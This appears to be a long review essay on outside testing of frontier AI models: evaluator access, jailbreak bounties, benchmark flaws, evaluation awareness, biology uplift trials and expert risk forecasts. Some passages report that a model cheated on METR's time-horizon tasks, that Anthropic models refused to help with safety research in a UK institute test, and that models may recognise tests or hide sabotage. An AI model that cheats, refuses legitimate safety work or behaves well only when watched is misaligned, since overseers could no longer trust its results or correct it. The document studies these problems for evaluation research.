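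Documentation of a model's training data, safeguards and internal test results lets outside testers check whether the company's public claims follow from its evidence. METR (2026) did this with a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. After reading the report and some non-public material, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could reach this useful finding without showing that the models were dangerous. But documents cannot replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester could know the entire training dataset and still miss a hidden backdoor.

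Companies have serious reasons to limit testers' access. Each additional tool could leak information. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its design, and with enough information about activations, an attacker might reconstruct part of the model. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several companies might also carry trade secrets between them without meaning to. Supervising testers also takes up the time of staff who are busy preparing a release.

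Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Testers can use temporary accounts and work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers and logs everything they do. For the most sensitive work, they can come to the company's offices. This is a good answer for grey-box tools, especially since companies have sold fine-tuning of some models to ordinary customers. It is weaker for full white-box access, because some of the privacy tools that would help are still too slow and cumbersome for very large models. Confidentiality agreements that stop testers from leaking can also stop them from warning the public, a drawback that people who make the security argument tend to leave out.

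### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Academics who test models without an agreement also risk losing their accounts mid-study or receiving legal threats. Testing a safeguard means trying to break it, which companies' terms of service often forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of these consequences discourages useful research. They called on companies to give people who test in good faith a legal promise not to sue them and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. More than 100 researchers backed the idea in an open letter.

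Longpre and a larger group, including software security experts, returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Someone who finds a security hole in ordinary software usually knows where to report it and what will happen next, but AI had few such routines. The group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on a wide range of problems, and a shared system for passing reports on. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, and the finder has no easy way to tell them all.

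Companies have adopted narrower versions of these ideas. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of dangerous questions. Both companies selected the participants, and OpenAI required its participants to sign confidentiality agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. These programmes find real flaws, but they protect people who look for the flaws a company wants to hear about. Researchers who report other problems uninvited, such as embarrassing evidence of bias, may have no such protection.

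### Tests that wear out or measure the wrong thing

Even outside evaluators with excellent access to a model can use a poor test. One common fault is contamination, where the questions or close copies end up in a model's training data and the model can do well from memory. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this by writing new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of memorisation. METR suspects a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, because it expects developers to train their models directly on very similar tasks.

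A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it and it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. The UK institute (AISI) has run into this problem with cyberattacks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat that trend and began to exceed what the tests could measure. AISI did not know whether the faster progress would last. Governments could tell that the threat had grown faster than expected, but not how much worse it had become.

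METR's time horizon measure reached a similar limit within about seven months. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours by its usual method, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. But the model cheated more often on METR's standard set-up than any public model before it. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, while excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval that extended to 11,400 hours. The 11.3-hour estimate fits METR's earlier judgement that the horizon would stay below 20 hours, though METR considers none of the three estimates robust. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, when an independent measurement would have been most useful.

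Many tests also fail to measure what their makers claim. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Roughly half covered concepts with vague or disputed meanings, such as reasoning or harmlessness. A low harmlessness score may be worrying, but it is hard to act on if researchers define the word differently. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was more than luck.

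METR's tasks are better defined than most, but they still give a distorted picture of real-world ability. METR found that agents could solve coding problems that take humans an hour but could also make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In early 2025, it measured little or no productivity gain for experienced programmers who used AI, even on short tasks. METR therefore treats its results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. This is sensible for software, where tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but may not be for biology, where researchers have to run trials with people to learn whether a model's answers help anyone in a laboratory.

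### When a model knows it is being tested

Even a new, well-designed test may be unreliable if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues list this among the reasons reliable testing before release has become harder, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

The UK institute tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second model acted as the user and simulated the computer system. The team varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research might change the model itself. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but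 every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. However, the two newest Anthropic models often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. Open refusal is easier to deal with than secret sabotage, but it could still slow safety work.

The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lower rates are only mildly reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The team therefore also asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. On ordinary coding tasks, the models did little better than guessing, and the best model scored 62%. They were better at identifying the sabotage tests.

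Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid if the model suspects it is being tested. If the task itself causes the suspicion, the same task would probably cause it in real use too, so the model's behaviour in the test would still be representative. This argument holds only if models encounter such tasks about as often in real use as in tests. The team acknowledges that it might miss a model that sabotages research only when confident it won't be caught.

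METR (2026) raised a similar concern about Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by the model's visible misconduct, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. By the same logic, a future model that behaves much better could be more worrying, as it might simply have learned to avoid detection. Since neither good nor bad behaviour settles the matter, METR argues that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems, which a short test before release does not provide.

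### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. For small rates the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

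If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, a model handling a million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

Safety tests often use few runs. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times in each of three scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die, and it never took the harmful action. Ten runs without a failure in one scenario are compatible with a true failure rate there as high as 26%. Pooling all 30 runs lowers that upper limit to about 10%, but only if the true rate is the same in all three scenarios, which is doubtful.

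METR used a monitor to search 51 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and found none that held up under a manual check. If the monitor caught every case, the upper bound on the rate of deliberate underperformance would be 5.7%. In an earlier trial, however, it caught only 79% of artificial examples, and at that detection rate the bound rises to 7.2%. METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample.

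The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers do not choose their questions at random, so a model that fails once in a million ordinary conversations may fail every time for someone who has found the right wording. Good testers therefore spend much of their time searching for failures instead of counting successes. Log-probabilities can help with some rare events because they let a tester directly estimate the chance of a particular short reply. They are much less useful for a long series of actions by an agent, which can go wrong in many ways.

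### The American rules in late 2026

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a federal testing scheme. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. That limit is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that the European code recommends. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence.

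The government has not published the details of its framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised it in August. The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, according to Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. They include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

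Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing which models the rules cover or what happens when one does badly. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to the UK institute. Other scientists also cannot check the results of the classified tests, so those results do not meet Bommasani's definition of rigorous evidence.

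Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a wider release. The think tank persistently criticizes this administration, but OpenAI publicly confirmed the request. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its products, so it would have had little reason to find out whether it could refuse. Both episodes took place before the date on the framework, so they show how the government behaved without it and are weaker evidence of how the framework itself works.

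Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. A yearly audit can examine whether a company's safety procedures work, which a one-week test of a single model cannot. But it is too infrequent to replace such tests. Outside evaluators examined four successive OpenAI models between August 2025 and June 2026.

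### How independent are the evaluators?

METR says the public should not treat its evaluations of OpenAI's models as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of the conclusions. It still considers the arrangement a good way to develop methods before anyone negotiates stricter terms.

Two cases offer some reassurance that outside evaluators report honestly rather than telling developers what they want to hear. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 but kept working with the company, testing another of its models that September. Apollo Research chose to give no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 rather than a hasty one.

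Even honest evaluators can mislead the public if developers choose what they examine. A company can invite a tester who specialises in a risk where its model does well, or allow a week for a question that needs a month. It can also decline to renew an agreement, which puts pressure on evaluators that need early access to stay relevant. The public may also not know who did the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

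Most of these problems have practical remedies. Developers could commit to giving evaluators a minimum level of access for a minimum period, before anyone knows how a model will perform, and let a neutral party decide what is too confidential to publish. A regulator or an independent fund could choose the evaluators and pay them. The European Union has gone further by giving itself the power to order evaluations. Elsewhere, developers can usually stop inviting an evaluator whose findings they dislike.

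## Trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the resources they already have. In biology, the usual comparison is with the internet, because anyone planning an attack can already read papers and watch laboratory videos online. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

A written test of an AI model cannot establish whether the model helps novices with dangerous biology. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Novices may also ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. To measure directly how much AI helps, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve.

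### Written plans and virology questions

The earliest studies looked at information and plans. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND published a red-team study, in which people play the attacker. Small teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to answer.

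OpenAI removed that obstacle in a study it published the same month. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of them were given a research version of GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but they concerned written plans, and the models soon improved.

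In 2025 researchers at SecureBio and their partners introduced the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, problems that people normally take to an experienced colleague. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. After that result, companies could no longer cite the gap between models and experts as evidence of low risk.

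High scores are now common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on a related test about human pathogens. All of them scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' 31%.

AI can also help novices with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and co-workers gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

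### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran one of the first trials at a laboratory bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes this pilot, in which ten employees without laboratory experience worked with or without ChatGPT. The AI group did somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

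The non-profit Active Site then ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group of 76 could use the internet, including videos and textbooks, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so the groups started with similar skills.

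The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written instructions. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

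Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, though Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

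The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, and two charitable funders paid for the trial. One forum representative sat on the advisory board that authorised publication. This is a conflict of interest, since a finding of little uplift suits the companies. Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind judging left little room to bias the result.

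### Only nine people finished

The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, only nine people across both groups, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the direction of the result.

The confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a relative effect in which AI multiplied the rate by about 2.1, and the trial could not rule out an effect of that size. Hong and colleagues later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

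The trial was more informative about absolute gains. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated with Newcombe's method (a standard formula for comparing two percentages), runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. It excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for but just includes a 6.6-point gain, which would double the 6.6% rate.

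Mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in the laboratory within eight weeks, but they may have doubled a small chance of success. Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people would try and what other obstacles they would face. The trial left out some of these obstacles, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project.

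To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it depends heavily on the easier tasks and is weaker evidence about completing all three core tasks.

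A larger trial would help. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some well-known biology benchmarks cost. One of its organisers, writing for METR, considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, because the work took a team of four more than a year.

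### Outdated models or clumsy hands?

Four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. The results therefore apply to models that the companies had already replaced. The trial's organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker written tests, which companies can repeat for every model.

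No comparable laboratory trial of newer models seems to have appeared since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviewed the field in September, still relied on this trial of mid-2025 models for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. Anthropic ran a planning trial of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, with biologists who had doctorates. Those with AI averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable. This is evidence that AI helps experts write plans, but it doesn't show what experts or novices could do in the laboratory.

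The original trial provides some evidence that newer models will help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

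Twelve of the 77 people in the AI group completed that task. The success rate is 21% when measured against 56 people, which looks like a failure of practical skill, but 41% when measured against 29. Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models also handle badly written questions better. A larger effect is therefore plausible in a new trial, though testing newer models on old questions doesn't measure what people do with the answers.

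Jia and other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They distinguish routine laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse require only the routine skills, so inexperience offers poor protection. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks of paid time.

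The participants' opinions fit both explanations. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so some of them may not have known how to use the models well.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with biological training can spot a false answer and already has the manual skills, so AI may make experts dangerous before it does much for beginners. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that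 make dangerous viruses more capable. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) calls these researchers "working scientists", and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm. The cases show demand from trained users but do not show how much the models helped. A trial with such users would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

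### Experts were wrong in both directions

Without data on actual attacks, researchers have also asked experts to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

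Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that o3 had already reached it in the spring of 2025, so the experts had underestimated what current models could do as well as how soon they would improve.

The early test score does not necessarily mean that the risk had already risen fivefold. People who imagined the ability arriving in the 2030s may have expected AI to have improved in many other ways by then. Their 1.5% may partly reflect those other changes, most of which had not happened when the score was reached. Still, the forecasting error is a reason to distrust reassurance based on what experts believe models can't do.

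Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. During the trial, the institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared their median answers with the actual results.

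| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the laboratory work best. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, but the ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. Experts had underestimated how well models would answer virology questions, but they overestimated how much the models would help a beginner in the laboratory.

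Most respondents changed their view of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right for a trial that so few people finished. The respondents also expected little from newer models. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If a new trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

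### The National Academies on biological design tools

Like chatbots, specialised AI models trained on biological data could increase biological risk. Scientists use these models to predict the shape of proteins or design new molecules. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies committee report requested by the US Department of Defense, examined whether such tools could help make something worse than existing pathogens. That question is more relevant to skilled users than to novices.

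The committee concluded that AI tools could already help design single molecules, including toxins, but could not design an entirely new virus. The tools also had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, partly because the data needed to train them did not exist. Someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory.

Some of the limits in the committee's description of 2025 have not lasted. According to Bettelheim and Owens, a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus. That virus infects bacteria, and predicting how a virus would behave in people is much harder.

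The committee had allowed for such changes. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains that the committee opposed blanket restrictions based on hypothetical dangers and recommended deciding in advance what to do if certain developments occurred. For example, if scientists assembled a large dataset linking viral genes to how easily a virus spreads, the government would reassess the risk and the need for safeguards. This approach avoids restricting useful research too early, but it works only if someone is watching for these developments and can act before others exploit them.

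### Safeguards before proof

AI companies added safeguards before the evidence was clear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter security and with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous biological questions. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model needed this protection, though it had not established that it did. In its own small planning trial, people with the model had scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

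Much of the case for this precaution rests on the size of the possible loss. Taken literally, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits until a trial shows danger will be unprotected during those months. And unlike the release of a pathogen, the precaution is reversible, because a company can loosen a filter on its own servers if later evidence is reassuring.

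One argument against the filters is that they block legitimate users by mistake. Vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as an attacker, and refusing to answer may delay work that would save lives. The filters also do nothing about open-weight models. An open-weight model from DeepSeek tied for third place on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, scoring 52% compared with 21.1% for experts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Determined users also get past the controls on closed models, and Anthropic says state-linked researchers routinely do so.

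Critics can also object to the standard of proof. "We cannot rule it out" is true of almost any risk studied in a small trial, and the Active Site result would not have allowed a company to rule out a doubling. If no realistic finding could lead a company to remove a safeguard, its decision to keep the safeguard doesn't depend on evidence.

On balance, the companies were right to act in 2025. Their models had just outscored the experts on the available tests, no results from a large laboratory trial were available, and the measures were reversible. The objection about proof remains strong for later years. Companies should say publicly which trial results would make them tighten or relax their filters, and let verified biologists bypass the filters in the meantime.

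Other safeguards do not depend on how much a model helps. Experts in the 2025 forecasting study thought that protections on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the annual risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a screening policy, according to the Congressional Research Service. It requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. The policy is narrower than the legal requirement that a group of scientists and companies had asked Congress for earlier that year, because its purchasing rule covers only these recipients.

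## Surveys and forecasts of what experts believe

The estimates of epidemic risk came from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for judgements or probabilities where data are scarce. Analysts use it on subjects from nuclear safety to terrorism. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe it as slow, expensive and prone to mental biases, so it usually needs an experienced facilitator. Experts also need some data on which to base their answers, and they have almost none for the worst outcomes feared from AI.

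The simplest way to find out what experts believe is to send many of them a questionnaire. Researchers can also question the same experts repeatedly, or bring them together to argue.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, using 18,459 working email addresses. It offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses (15%). The invitation described the subject only vaguely, so that people who worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. The group checked for non-response bias and found no large effect.

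Three randomly chosen groups estimated the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", each with a different wording.

| Outcome to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. The 3.2-point gap between the means, from groups of 661 and 1,321 people, is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

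About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The answers about timing depended even more on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked instead about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. They could not explain the gap. People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder.

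The format of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw the odds of other rare events.

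### Who counts as an expert?

AI researchers understand the technology, but few study how it might cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. This may be because the arguments are convincing or because people who already worry spend more time on the subject, but the survey cannot separate these explanations.

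A later poll shows how much the choice of respondents could matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly altered version of the first extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, though AI had also advanced a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys.

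### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same group of people regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, and its first three rounds. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The institute chose many of them because policymakers would be likely to consult them, so they are not a random sample of any profession. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

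In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans, and 28% to a "slow" one with few improvements.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, so professional background explains little of the disagreement. Differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Relying on a single well-chosen expert would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

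The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists raised their expectations of AI's impact only modestly over the next nine months. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

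In the same round, experts also gave forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050. These answers imply a probability of roughly 40% (half of 80%) for AGI by 2050, not 50%.

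In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The estimates for rapid progress are more than 12 times as high for 2030 and five times as high for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that one reason for the higher risk is that fast progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

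These numbers do not show whether experts have become more worried since 2023, because the surveys covered different outcomes. The earlier survey covered extinction and permanent disempowerment. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity might not lead to either, and AI could disempower people without killing them.

Panellists considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put it at 70% and the public at 35%. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

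Governments already see work of this kind. Bengio and colleagues drew on research by the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts in their 2026 report. Governments should also look at the panel's next round, on benefits, because the risk forecasts alone cannot show whether rapid progress would be worth it. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the possible gains.

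### Months of argument

The institute had earlier tested whether discussion would bring the views of experts and skilled forecasters closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months with 169 experts and superforecasters. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and later in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

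In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues reported that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 2.1%. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. Neither group changed the other's mind much.

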